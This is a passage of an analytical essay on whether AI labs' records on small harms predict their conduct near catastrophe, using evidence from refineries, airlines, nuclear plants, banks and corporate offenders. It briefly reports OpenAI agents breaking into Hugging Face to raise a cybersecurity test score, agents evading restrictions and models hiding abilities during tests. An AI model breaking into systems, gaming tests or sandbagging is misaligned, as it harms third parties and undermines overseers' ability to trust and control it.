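In March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. A panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, examined safety at BP's American refineries and reported in 2007. In a passage that Elliott and colleagues quote, the panel found that BP had emphasised personal safety for years and greatly reduced injuries, but had not emphasised process safety as much. BP took its falling injury rates as a sign that its processes were also under control, which gave it "a false sense of confidence".

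BP had therefore relied on the success claim to judge itself. Its injury record had improved, but the Baker Panel criticized the company for treating that improvement as evidence about a different kind of risk. The Esso gas plant at Longford in Australia also had an excellent safety record before a catastrophic fire there. Two disasters are too few to show how often a good injury record precedes one, but they show that a large company with every reason to understand its own hazards can wrongly infer from such a record that it has the risk of disaster under control.

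The sociologist Andrew Hopkins, who studied Longford, argued that companies focus on what they measure at the expense of what they don't, so a campaign to reduce injuries can leave them complacent about explosions. Elliott and colleagues point out that fewer injuries soon lower the cost of workers' compensation, while the savings from preventing an explosion are distant and hard to see. This resembles Karnofsky's doubt about AI labs, since a company can have commercial reasons to reduce injuries but none to prevent a rare disaster.

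The oil industry's later remedy was to count a different set of small failures. The American Petroleum Institute's Recommended Practice 754, first published in 2010, sorts process-safety indicators into four tiers. Tier 1 covers the more serious releases of material from the process, and Tier 2 covers the lesser ones. Tier 3 covers challenges to the safety systems, such as pressure exceeding a safe limit, and Tier 4 covers the plant's discipline, such as whether it finishes inspections on time. The tiers keep the shape of Heinrich's triangle, but they all concern the same danger, and falls and cuts are counted separately.

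A made-up example shows why this should work better. Suppose pressure rises too high 100 times a year at each of two refineries. The relief system fails to respond properly 1 percent of the time at the first and 10 percent at the second, and one in 50 of these failures ends in an explosion. The first refinery can then expect an explosion every 50 years and the second every five. Even the second has about an 80 percent chance of getting through any given year without one, so an observer who waits for explosions may need a decade to tell the two apart. Counting workers who slipped on the stairs would not help, but an observer who counts relief system failures will see about one at the first refinery and ten at the second within a year.

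The method warns only of explosions that would come through the relief system, and a refinery with a perfect relief system can still blow up because of a corroded pipe. The method also relies on staff to report failures that did no harm, and on managers to treat them as warnings.

### Airlines

Airlines seem a likely place to find a link between minor faults and fatal crashes, because both can involve the same aircraft, crews and mechanics. In *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (Flight Safety Foundation, 2000), Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang compared each major US airline's rate of nonfatal incidents and accidents from January 1990 to March 1996 with its passengers' risk of being killed on a randomly chosen flight in the same period.

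Barnett and Wang found that airlines' rates of nonfatal events were negatively correlated with their passengers' risk of death. On a scale from −1 (a perfect inverse relationship) to 1 (a perfect match), the correlation was −0.10 for incidents alone. It fell to −0.29 for nonfatal accidents and −0.34 for serious ones, though it should have risen if more severe events were better predictors. Similarly, between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, reported incidents and accidents per flight doubled on the major domestic airlines, while passengers' risk of death fell by two thirds. Barnett and Wang concluded that data on nonfatal events do not help to measure an airline's current safety, though they thought engineers should still learn from every event.

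The result is weaker evidence against judging airlines by their track records than it seems, because there were so few fatal accidents to predict. The established national airlines flew 44.7 million flights between 1987 and 1996 and had 15 accidents that killed passengers. USAir had the worst record, with more than half of the losses. Barnett and Wang calculated that if all the airlines were equally safe, there would still be an 11 percent chance that the unluckiest one would do at least that badly. USAir's death risk was about five times that of its rivals in that decade, after being about a fifth of theirs in the previous one.

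If the airlines hardly differed in true risk, no record could have ranked them by risk, not even their record of fatal crashes. The negative correlations may also be due to chance. Airlines that all meet the same strict standard may differ too little to be ranked, but it would be rash to assume that AI labs all meet such a standard.

Barnett and Wang also found that the risk of death was about 1 in 8 million on domestic jet flights in rich countries, but about 1 in 600,000 on routes between rich and poor countries. On those routes, airlines from rich countries did no better than airlines from poor ones. These figures rest on a small number of crashes, but they suggest that the difficulty of the environment mattered more than which company was flying, and that an airline's good record on easy routes was a poor guide to its results on hard ones.

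### Violations at nuclear plants

Safety violations reflect an operator's conduct more directly than injuries do, because an operator can break a rule without anyone being hurt. But violations are recorded only if someone notices them. *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (Feinstein, 1989) used more than a thousand inspections by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to separate how often plants broke the rules from how often inspectors caught them. It then examined how the violations that inspectors missed were related to abnormal occurrences, the regulator's term for events that matter for public safety.

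The number of violations recorded can depend heavily on the inspector. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, compared the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regional offices and found that the office with the fewest reactors and the fewest inspection hours had recorded the most minor findings. The offices differed less in serious findings. If public complaints about AI labs follow the same pattern, a long list of minor complaints may reflect who was watching the lab, and a few grave complaints would be a fairer basis for comparing labs.

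The number of reported events can also reflect how honestly an organization reports them. Bizet (2017) found that local monitoring of nuclear plants made managers follow the reporting rules more closely but did not change how much care they took over safety. A monitored plant would therefore appear to have become less safe when it had only become more open. AI labs that publish their own failures face the same problem, because critics can use the disclosures against them while a more secretive rival appears to have no failures.

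*Organizational Factors Influencing Improvements in Nuclear Power Plants* (Nichols, Marcus and colleagues, 1992), a draft report for the Commission, examined whether several kinds of record predicted later trouble at 58 plants. The records were mostly from 1985 and 1986, and the results they were used to predict were from 1987 and 1988. For most indicators, the best predictor was the plant's own past result on that indicator. Plants with many emergency shutdowns went on to have many more, and the same was true of safety system failures.

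A plant's record on one indicator was a much less reliable predictor of its record on another. Plants with more major violations in 1985 later had more radiation exposure but fewer failures of safety systems. One possible reason is that a citation from the regulator pushes a plant to repair what the inspectors found. If so, a record of violations is evidence both that a plant was careless and that it has since been made to pay attention. A plant's past record of "significant events", the regulator's category for more serious incidents, did not significantly predict even its own later record of them.

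Plants whose parent companies relied more on alternative energy sources also had more significant events and more safety system failures. Nichols and colleagues suspect that nuclear staff took this reliance as a sign that their work was not important to the company, but acknowledge that poor results may instead have led the company to turn away from nuclear power. They also warn the regulator not to relax about plants with good records, because their statistics cannot rule out a major accident at a plant that seems to be running well.

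### Shared hazards and shared barriers

In these industries, small events seem to predict large ones best when both involve the same hazard and the same barrier, meaning the equipment, rule or check that should keep the hazard from doing harm. For example, a roof fall in an empty tunnel involves the same hazard and barrier as one that kills a miner, while a cut hand at a poultry plant has neither in common with a toxic gas release at a refinery. The nuclear indicators that predicted their own later values are the extreme case, since the earlier and later events are of the same kind.

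Differences in sample size could also explain the different results. Yorio and Moore had 668 fatal years, Elliott and colleagues had 53 sites with major accidents, and Barnett and Wang had a handful of crashes. The chemical and airline data had too few cases to detect an effect of 2 percent per near miss, so the industries may differ less than their results suggest.

Comparing two kinds of incident within one study avoids this difficulty. In the year before a death, mines had 6.7 times as many near misses per hour worked as other mines, but only 2.1 times as many lost-day injuries. That fits the idea of a shared hazard, but it is not conclusive. Underground mines would produce the same pattern, and the gap almost disappears after controls, with odds ratios of 1.02 and 1.01.

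The same safeguard can also protect against different hazards. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, argues that an inspector who finds a faulty calculation at a nuclear plant has also found a second problem, because training, procedures, supervisors' reviews, tests and audits all failed to catch it. The error may be harmless, but the same reviewers may also be checking calculations that protect the reactor.

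Critics of AI labs can use this to sort the evidence. If the same review covers tests for sycophancy and for biological weapons, OpenAI's missing test for sycophancy is evidence about a barrier that would also help prevent a catastrophe, even though the hazards differ. A decision to allow erotic content for adults may be unwise, but no check need have failed. An AI agent that evades a restriction during a routine task is more informative than either, because the hazard is a small version of losing control and the barrier is the monitoring that should have stopped the agent.

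The same reasoning can count against the critics. Suppose a lab tests for dangerous capabilities with a separate team, under separate rules, and that team can stop a release by itself. The lab's failures with ordinary chatbot content would then be as poor a guide to that team's conduct as BP's injury rates were to the risk of disaster at its refineries. Before relying on the lab's record, an outsider would have to find out which checks apply to both ordinary content and dangerous capabilities.

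## Do misconduct and risk-taking persist in banks and other companies?

Accident counts reflect luck as well as conduct, because a careful plant can have a bad year. Researchers can measure conduct more directly by studying decisions, such as how much a bank borrows, whether an adviser cheats a client or whether a company obeys pollution rules. Their evidence bears on both persistence and transfer. Persistence means that an organisation repeats its conduct over time, as when a bank borrows too heavily before one crisis and again before the next. Transfer means that carelessness about one kind of risk goes with carelessness about another, as when the same bank also mishandles its customers' data. Using an AI lab's track record to predict its conduct when catastrophe is possible requires both, because a catastrophe would come later than today's chatbot harms and differ from them in kind.

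### The same banks in two crises

In August 1998 Russia defaulted on its debt, and investors around the world sold risky assets to raise cash. Citigroup and Chase Manhattan lost about half their stock-market value within two months. A larger crisis began in 2007, again with heavy losses and forced sales. In *This Time Is the Same*, Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz (2011) asked whether the banks that suffered most in the first crisis also suffered most in the second.

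If banks learn from a bad experience, those that did worst in the 1998 crisis should have become more cautious and done relatively well in 2007. If a bank's weakness comes from a business model that it keeps, the same banks should do badly in both crises. If every crisis is different, a bank's performance in the first should not predict its performance in the second. Executives favoured the first explanation. In March 2008, six months before Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, its chief executive said, "We learned a ton in '98."

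The sample was 347 American banks and other financial firms that were publicly traded in both 1998 and 2006. In the first crisis, the average bank's shares fell 26 percent between 3 August 1998 and their lowest point that year. In the second, from July 2007 to December 2008, the average bank's shares lost 31 percent a year. Each extra percentage point that a bank lost in 1998 was associated with an extra loss of 0.66 points a year in the later crisis. On that estimate, a bank that lost 40 percent in 1998 would later do about 13 points a year worse than one that lost 20 percent.

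Some of this link reflects features that anyone could have read from the banks' accounts. When the researchers controlled for size, leverage (how much a bank borrows relative to its shareholders' money) and several other features, the link shrank by about a quarter. The remaining link was about as strong as the effect of leverage.

Banks with worse returns in 1998 were also more likely to fail later. Of the 347 banks, 26 (7.5 percent) had failed by the end of 2009. A 1998 return that was one standard deviation (12.5 points) lower raised the probability of failure by about 5 percentage points. That is a large increase relative to the overall rate of 7.5 percent, but about seven in eight banks with the lower return would still survive.

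The link came almost entirely from the worst performers. Fahlenbrach and colleagues sorted the banks into fifths by their 1998 returns. In the later crisis, the worst fifth's returns were about 23 percentage points a year lower than the best fifth's, or 17 points after controls. The three groups in between did not differ reliably from the best. As with injury rates at chemical plants, a very bad record was somewhat informative, but a good record was hardly a better sign than a mediocre one. The link also held only among the larger half of the banks.

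Of the banks in the worst third in 1998, 51 (44 percent) were in the worst third again in the later crisis. Chance alone would have produced about 39 (33 percent). An investor would want to know this, but more than half of the banks in the worst third in 1998 were not there the second time.

### What the banks had kept

The link was no stronger among the 43 percent of banks that had the same chief executive in 1998 and 2006, which suggests that reckless chief executives who stayed in the job don't explain it. As at NASA, the cause seems to have persisted when the leaders changed.

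In the three years before the later crisis, the 51 banks that did badly in both crises grew their assets 70 percent faster than other banks. Their leverage was about 30 percent higher, and short-term debt, which lenders can refuse to renew in a panic, made up 18 percent of their liabilities, against 8.5 percent at other banks. The same differences existed before 1998. Across the whole sample, banks that lost more in 1998 also borrowed more and grew faster before the later crisis. These choices are the study's closest measure of conduct, because a bank decides how fast to grow and how to fund itself, while its share price also depends on luck.

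These habits explain only part of the link. Controlling for asset growth reduced it by about a quarter, and controlling for short-term funding made no difference. The journal version of *This Time Is the Same* (2012) names a lasting "risk culture" as another possible cause, though nobody measured culture directly. A persistent business model also need not be a sign of bad character. Fahlenbrach and colleagues point out that the banks may have been serving their shareholders well, if the profits they expected in good years outweighed the risk of a rare collapse. The motive may not matter much for a forecast, because a lab that depends on rapid growth and constant fundraising could keep taking the same risks under well-meaning leaders.

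Some banks may still have learned from 1998 and bought assets that seemed safer but then collapsed in 2007. Fahlenbrach and colleagues could not rule this out, because there is no good way to measure how risky an asset looked beforehand. They could show only that the banks that did badly in both crises had kept their risky funding and fast growth.

A bigger problem for critics of AI labs is that the earlier record in this study also came from a crisis, in 1998. To check that the result did not simply reflect some general quality of the banks, the researchers repeated the analysis with calm periods. Stock returns from a calm stretch of 1997 did not predict losses in 2007 and 2008, and losses in 1998 did not predict returns in the calm period of 2005 and 2006. The study therefore shows persistence within one kind of event, a financial panic, and does not show that performance carries over from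 one kind of event to another. For an AI lab, the nearest equivalent of 1998 would be an earlier emergency with a dangerous model. A complaint about chatbot content in an ordinary month looks more like 1997, although a bank's share price in a calm year is a poor measure of how carefully it handled small problems.

### Advisers who cheat again

Data on financial advisers test more directly whether misconduct persists. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) covers all financial advisers in the United States from 2005 to 2015, a group that makes up about a tenth of employment in finance and insurance. About 7 percent had a record of misconduct, and they were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

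This link is much stronger than the ones in mining or banking, but a clean record still offers little assurance. If 7 percent of advisers offend at five times the average rate, they commit about 35 percent of new misconduct. The other 65 percent comes from advisers with no record, who either had not offended before or had not been caught. A client who avoids advisers with a record therefore cuts the risk only to about 70 percent of the average.

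How a firm treats offenders affects how far its misconduct record can be trusted. About half of financial advisers lose their jobs after misconduct, and 44 percent of those who do find new ones in financial services, so roughly 22 of every 100 offenders move to another firm in the industry. Dismissing them improves the old firm's record but doesn't make the industry much safer, because the new employer takes on someone with a higher risk of offending.

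At some of the largest firms, more than 15 percent of advisers have misconduct records. In a summary of the work, Matvos and Seru suggest that some firms may be "specializing" in misconduct and serving unsophisticated customers, while others stay clean. If they are right, a firm's misconduct persists partly because of whom it hires and which customers it seeks. An outsider who credits a firm for dismissing an offender should also look at whom it recruits.

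The fivefold figure is evidence that misconduct persists in individuals within one line of work. It doesn't show that an adviser who overcharges clients would also be careless about, say, fire safety. The bank study's weak results for chief executives might lead readers to overlook the people in a lab, but the fivefold figure suggests that they deserve attention as well as the lab's structure.

### Companies that break the law repeatedly

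Criminologists have found a similar concentration among companies. *Understanding Corporate Criminal Careers* (Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies that covered at least five years of corporate offending. In general, many companies offend occasionally, some offend often, and others never do. In the first half of the twentieth century, the criminologist Edwin Sutherland traced the records of 70 large American corporations over an average of 45 years. Most had broken the law at least once, some often enough to count as chronic offenders.

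One of the largest samples in the review consists of 2,952 companies that broke environmental rules in England between 2000 and 2016. The Environment Agency dealt with 528 of them, or 18 percent, more than once. These repeat offenders committed just over half of the 4,866 recorded offences. The odds of reoffending were about three times as high for large companies as for small and medium-sized ones, and about 2.6 times as high for utilities as for companies in professional and administrative services. Companies less than about three years old had 1.7 times the odds of older ones. A fine for the first offence made no detectable difference to whether a company offended again.

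Much of this may reflect differences in how many chances companies had to offend and be caught. A large water company runs many sewage works, so it has many more chances to breach a permit than a small builder, and inspectors probably watch it more closely. The odds ratios do not adjust for the number of sites. Every company in the data had also offended at least once, so the figures cannot compare past offenders with companies that had clean records. They show that offences cluster in a minority of companies, but not how much of the clustering is due to those companies' behaviour.

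Follow-up inspections can add to the clustering of violations. Kluin and colleagues note that inspectors who find a serious violation usually return to check on the repair, and may find more violations when they do. The later violations are then recorded partly because the first one prompted another visit.

The review has the least evidence on whether one kind of misconduct predicts another. Most of the studies covered only one or two types of offence, so they can't show whether a company that pollutes also fixes prices or endangers its workers. Kluin and colleagues explain that a company that keeps breaking the same rule may simply lack the expertise to comply with it. The remedy is then to supply that expertise, and there is little reason to expect violations elsewhere. A company that breaks many unrelated rules is more likely to have a problem in its culture or structure, which could lead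 it to break other rules too.

Individual criminals tend to commit a variety of offences instead of specialising, but the same may not be true of companies, whose departments may have little to do with one another. There are some signs that misconduct in one area of a company goes with misconduct in others. Companies that break environmental, labour or consumer-protection rules may also be more likely to have to correct their published accounts, which would be hard to explain by a lack of expertise in any one area. However, false accounts and broken labour rules can both save money or make results look better in the short run. The pattern could therefore arise because companies cut corners wherever doing so is profitable, which would not imply anything about rare disasters.

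### A good response that did not carry over

Good conduct can also fail to persist. In 1982 someone killed seven people in the Chicago area by putting cyanide into capsules of Tylenol, a painkiller made by a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson. The company recalled about 31 million bottles and brought the drug back in tamper-resistant packaging. Business schools came to teach its response as a model. In 2009 the same subsidiary had packets of another painkiller, Motrin, on sale with pills that might not dissolve properly. It hired contractors to buy the packets from shops while posing as ordinary customers, rather than announcing a recall at once.

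The managers of 1982 had long since left, but the company's position had also changed. In 1982 the culprit was an outsider, so an open recall made the company look like it was protecting customers from a criminal. In 2009 the fault was in the company's own product, and an announcement would have drawn attention to its manufacturing. The case shows that candour about someone else's wrongdoing is weak evidence of candour about one's own. Similarly, a lab's prompt reports of criminals misusing its chatbot are weak evidence that it would be as open about failures in its own safety tests. The case does not show a company behaving worse as the stakes rise, because the Motrin problem was far less dangerous than cyanide.

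### How prosecutors weigh a record

American prosecutors have several times changed how much they count a company's past against it. In October 2021 the deputy attorney general, Lisa Monaco, told them to consider all of a company's previous misconduct when settling a criminal case, including civil and regulatory matters, foreign cases and conduct unlike the offence under investigation. Repeat offenders account for 10 to 20 percent of the Justice Department's corporate criminal resolutions, according to WilmerHale (2022), a law firm.

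Her instruction assumed that a company's past misconduct predicts a good deal about its conduct in other areas, and business lawyers objected. In *The Monaco Memo*, published by the legal institute of the US Chamber of Commerce, Stieglitz and Kuwana (2022) warned that prosecutors might now punish a company for "wholly unrelated conduct, no matter how distant in time." They cited the British bank NatWest Markets. The department had demanded a guilty plea from it, partly because of two civil settlements in which the bank and its parent had admitted no wrongdoing. They also complained that the department had offered no data to support its new approach. The Chamber is a business lobby with an interest in lighter treatment, but the objection has merit. An old offence by different managers in another part of a company may be very weak evidence about the company now, and a settlement without an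 admission leaves it unclear whether there was an offence at all.

The department conceded much of this within a year. In September 2022, *Further Revisions to Corporate Criminal Enforcement Policies* (Monaco, 2022) told prosecutors that some past misconduct reveals more than other misconduct. Prosecutors should generally give less weight to criminal cases settled more than ten years before the current conduct, and to civil or regulatory cases settled more than five years before it. They should give the most weight to recent American criminal cases and to misconduct that involved the same staff or managers. They should also compare a company in a heavily regulated industry with similar companies, which corrects for some of the exposure that distorts the English pollution figures.

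Those discounts remain in the U.S. Department of Justice's current handbook for prosecutors. Under the handbook, prosecutors should also consider whether the old and new misconduct had the same root cause and whether the misconduct reflects broader weaknesses in how the company complies with the law. They should give minimal weight to offences by a business the company later bought, provided the company has dealt with the cause and brought the business into a sound compliance programme.

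In March 2026 the department added its first enforcement policy for all corporate criminal cases except antitrust. It will decline to prosecute a company that reports its own misconduct, cooperates fully and repairs the damage, unless there are aggravating circumstances such as "corporate recidivism". According to Morgan Lewis (2026), another law firm, this means an earlier criminal conviction or settlement that either dates from the past five years or concerned similar misconduct. The previous version, which covered only one division of the department, required the earlier case to be both recent and similar, according to Corporate Compliance Insights, but now either seems to be enough. Counting a recent but unrelated case assumes that misconduct transfers from one area to another, while counting an old but similar one assumes that it persists over time. Prosecutors still have wide discretion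 over how to apply this test, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ announces its first Department-wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026).

These rules reflect the judgement of people who deal with corporate offenders, but they don't measure how well a record predicts later conduct. They also serve purposes other than prediction. For example, a prosecutor may treat a repeat offender more harshly because it ignored a warning. By contrast, the rules of evidence in American trials generally forbid using a defendant's character to show that the defendant acted in keeping with it on a particular occasion. *Criminal Corporate Character* (2013) observes that everybody reasons this way in daily life.

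A critic of an AI lab could still ask the prosecutors' questions about management and root cause. By those criteria, a privacy violation from eight years ago, under executives who have since left, would matter little. A safety test that the lab skipped last year to meet a launch date would matter much more if the same executives still set launch dates, even if the test only checked for flattery.

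## Would a lab have reasons to act differently near catastrophe?

The same executives may set a lab's launch dates differently once a launch could help start a pandemic. This would be a regime change, meaning a shift in incentives, attention or decision-makers that makes a lab act differently when the stakes are high than when they are low. It could make a careless lab careful, or the reverse.

### Reasons to expect more care

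A lab's leaders have a selfish reason to prevent a catastrophe, because it could harm them too. An engineered pandemic could kill an executive, along with family, colleagues and investors. Most smaller harms don't give leaders this reason. An executive who approves a flattering chatbot, for example, is unlikely to be among the people it harms.

However, selfish people consider only their own lives and those of a few others. Some climbers accept a 1 percent chance of dying to reach a summit. If an executive accepted the same odds to build a world-changing AI system, and failure would kill all 8 billion people, the expected number of deaths would be 80 million. An executive who thinks a rival will build the system anyway may also believe that holding back would make them little safer.

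Large dangers also bring in people who would ignore a dispute about how polite a chatbot is, including board members and government officials. In June 2026, the US government froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). OpenAI hoped to avoid the same treatment, so it agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. Predictions based only on the labs' earlier releases would have missed this major influence. But the officials had no established rules to work from, so they can't be relied on to step in at the right moment.

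Forecasters might underrate such responses because of what the researcher Stefan Schubert calls sleepwalk bias, the tendency to predict that people will walk into a disaster when they would act to avoid it. He suggests that this happens because extending a trend is easier than working out how people will react to it, and because many predictions are partly warnings, which turn out false if people heed them. His examples include Karl Marx's expectation that the ruling classes would do nothing to avert a revolution, and predictions of disaster from the Y2K software bug. On this view, a critic who extrapolates from rushed chatbot launches forgets that the lab can also see the danger growing.

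It would be easy to make a rival list of disasters that people saw coming but failed to prevent, such as the Second World War and the collapse of major fisheries. Nobody seems to have taken a representative sample of warnings and counted how many came true. Schubert treats the bias as one consideration among several, and accepts that people are more likely to sleepwalk when they can't see a danger in time or can't act on it. Some AI dangers may be like this, because developers have little to react to if a model hides its abilities during tests.

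One danger became visible in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in an effort to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", a passage quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). (Alignment is the problem of making AI systems act as people intend.)

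A competitor also reacted to the incident. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives the break-in and AI's growing role in building its own successors as his two reasons for wanting slower progress. He urges every leading lab to act as if the break-in had happened to it. We would expect such reactions if Schubert's argument is right. But OpenAI's pause came after the break-in, and a first catastrophe might leave no chance to respond.

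### Promises to slow down

Some labs have promised in advance to change their behaviour. In its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years. OpenAI made the promise because it feared that the last stage before AGI could become a race without time for precautions.

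The clause left OpenAI to judge whether a rival was close enough and careful enough. William Saunders, who worked on OpenAI's alignment teams for three years, recalls that the clause seemed mostly unrealistic. In its 2023 statement, OpenAI still listed the clause and a cap on shareholders' returns among the arrangements that gave it good incentives. The cap was supposed to reduce the temptation to deploy something catastrophically dangerous for profit.

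OpenAI dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025. Desmarais (2026) reports in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing* that the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 do not mention stepping aside for a rival. Instead, OpenAI writes that it expects to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". OpenAI had designed both safeguards for when AGI was close, but as that time approached, it removed one and left the other out of its new principles.

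Newer promises concern a joint slowdown. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing. "I think so," he replied (*Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026). In June, Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Within days, Altman and Pachocki called for an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown when needed (*Built for broad benefit*, 2026).

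The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades labs on safety, objects that none of the three committed to move first. The proposals also do not specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. Anthropic, which had by then removed a commitment to pause from its own safety framework, acknowledges that a credible pause would have to settle these points. It argues that one lab pausing alone would mostly change which lab leads. OpenAI promised even less than Anthropic. Altman and Pachocki describe what the world should be able to do without committing OpenAI to any action.

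Fortune (2026) reported that in July more than 1,200 employees of leading labs, including Amodei and Pachocki, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. Semafor reported that Hassabis proposed that labs share new models with a standards body 30 days before launch, and that a slowdown could follow if the body found major risks. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) recounts that Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk all endorsed Amodei's essay within nine hours of its publication on 12 September.

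Anthropic committed on its own to only one of the three steps in Amodei's plan, which is to give outside evaluators ongoing access to the company, much like that of employees. The other two steps, which would limit the pace of progress, depend on competitors and governments. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, but says that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely. He has also proposed a pause of 60 to 90 days before a lab uses a new model to develop the next one, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026).

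Statements like these are some evidence that leaders take the danger seriously, but they don't help much in predicting which labs would slow down, because labs with records as different as Anthropic's and xAI's endorsed the same plan.

### Reasons to expect less care

The main reason for pessimism is that delay becomes more expensive as the market grows. Imagine two evenly matched labs, one of which could remove a 1 percent risk of catastrophe by delaying a launch for three months. The delay would cut its chance of winning the market from 50 to 40 percent. In expectation, that costs the lab $2 billion if the market is worth $20 billion, and $200 billion if it is worth $2 trillion.

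Labs already mention larger sums than that. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and advertising a $30 trillion market while its chief executive called for restraint. The figure is a sales pitch about potential revenue, but it is a sign of what investors hope to gain and might resent losing.

If both labs delay together, each keeps its 50 percent chance and gives up much less than it would by pausing alone. A lab can therefore sincerely support a joint pause and still refuse to pause alone. But a joint pause is fragile, because once one lab stops, the other can improve its chances by secretly continuing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab does better by continuing whether or not the other stops, though both would prefer that both stop. Anthropic describes the incentive to "defect quietly" as enormous.

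Competition between countries adds to the pressure. Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states, chiefly China. If Chinese labs catch up as the technology becomes more dangerous, labs in democracies will have less room to slow down when the need for caution is greater.

Racing can also change what people consider justified. Saunders defines racing as doing something that would otherwise harm the world because one thinks it is better to win than to let a rival win. A lab proud of its safety record may find this reasoning especially persuasive, so a good record on small harms could help it excuse a large risk.

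Saunders saw a form of this reasoning while OpenAI was drafting its safety framework. In the first draft, OpenAI did not say whether it would release models at the most severe risk level, which covered threats such as a new pathogen that could kill millions. A senior executive asked, in effect, whether the company might sometimes want to release them. Saunders and several colleagues objected, and OpenAI committed not to release such models unless it could reduce the risk. The executive's question suggests that people can use good intentions to defend an extreme gamble, but the outcome shows that employees can get a lab to rule it out in advance.

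### Harms too large to pay for

The law normally encourages caution by making companies pay for the harm they cause. The economist Steven Shavell analysed a gap in this incentive in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company is judgment-proof when it owns too little to pay the damages a court could order. It can lose only what it owns, so once the damages exceed that amount, a larger harm costs it nothing more.

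The table below shows how this affects a company worth $500 billion. In this example, courts make the company pay for any harm it causes, up to everything it owns, and each precaution would remove the risk completely.

| Possible harm | Probability | Expected cost to society | Expected cost to the company | Cost of the precaution | Does the company take it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 10% | $200 million | $200 million | $100 million | Yes |
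| $300 billion | 1% | $3 billion | $3 billion | $2 billion | Yes |
| $5 trillion | 1% | $50 billion | $5 billion | $10 billion | No |

Society would spend $10 billion to avoid an expected loss of $50 billion, but the company would save itself only $5 billion, so it skips the precaution. The company followed the same rule in all three cases, but an observer who had watched it prevent the two smaller harms would have thought it careful. In general, if a harm of size *H* has probability *p* and the company is worth *W*, society expects to lose *pH*, while the company expects to lose *p* times the smaller of *H* and *W*.

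The cap matters only for harms greater than the company's value. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like OpenAI's could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The largest labs could in principle pay for much of that. Anthropic was valued at almost $1 trillion by June 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*). A company worth exactly $1 trillion would expect to lose $10 billion from the risk in the last row, so it would break even on the precaution. A lab therefore has more to lose as its value grows, but this helps only if the harm it could cause doesn't grow as fast.

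Liability looks even weaker as a reason for caution when compared with the cost of delay. A lab with an even chance of winning a $2 trillion market is worth about $1 trillion, so a 1 percent risk of losing everything costs it an expected $10 billion. The three-month delay in the earlier example would cost it $200 billion. Most of that money would go to the rival, so society would lose far less from the delay than the lab would.

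These examples assume the law works well, but a court may fail to trace a disaster to a particular lab, and after the worst disasters there might be no courts. If Anyone Builds It adds that a company can stay competitive after being punished. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015, and crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, yet both companies are still among the largest in their industries. These cases are hand-picked, but they show that a company that cut corners can survive a large settlement. Amodei wants safety regulation in addition to liability, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability is vital but not enough on its own.

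### Good behaviour while little is at stake

A lab might also behave well now to win trust that it can exploit later. The economist Joel Sobel modelled this strategy in *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), where one person relies on information from another who may be a friend or an enemy. An enemy may tell the truth for some time, because a reputation for honesty will make a later lie more valuable.

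In a two-round example, a regulator lets a lab test its own models without knowing whether the lab is trustworthy or opportunistic. Hiding a bad result would gain the lab $1 million in the first round and $1 billion in the second. If the regulator detects cheating in the first round, it will take over the testing.

An opportunistic lab reports honestly in the first round, because it would be foolish to risk the billion for a million. It then cheats in the second round, when it has no later round to protect. A trustworthy lab reports honestly both times. The regulator therefore can't tell from an honest first-round report which kind of lab it is dealing with.

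In practice, some opportunists are too impatient or clumsy to wait. Suppose there are 100 opportunistic labs and 100 trustworthy ones. In the first round, 20 of the opportunistic labs cheat and the regulator notices every time, while five of the trustworthy labs make an honest error that looks the same. Only five of the 25 labs with a bad round are trustworthy, compared with 95 of the 175 with a clean one. A bad round therefore lowers the probability that a lab is trustworthy from 50 to 20 percent, but a clean round raises it only to 54 percent.

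Under the model, a lab's bad conduct is stronger evidence of how it will act later than its good conduct is. Good conduct is weak evidence when even an untrustworthy lab would find it worthwhile. But a lab that misbehaves when it has little to lose by being honest is unlikely to be honest when it has much more to lose. Poor records were also more informative than good ones among chemical plants and banks, though nobody has shown that strategic behaviour was the reason.

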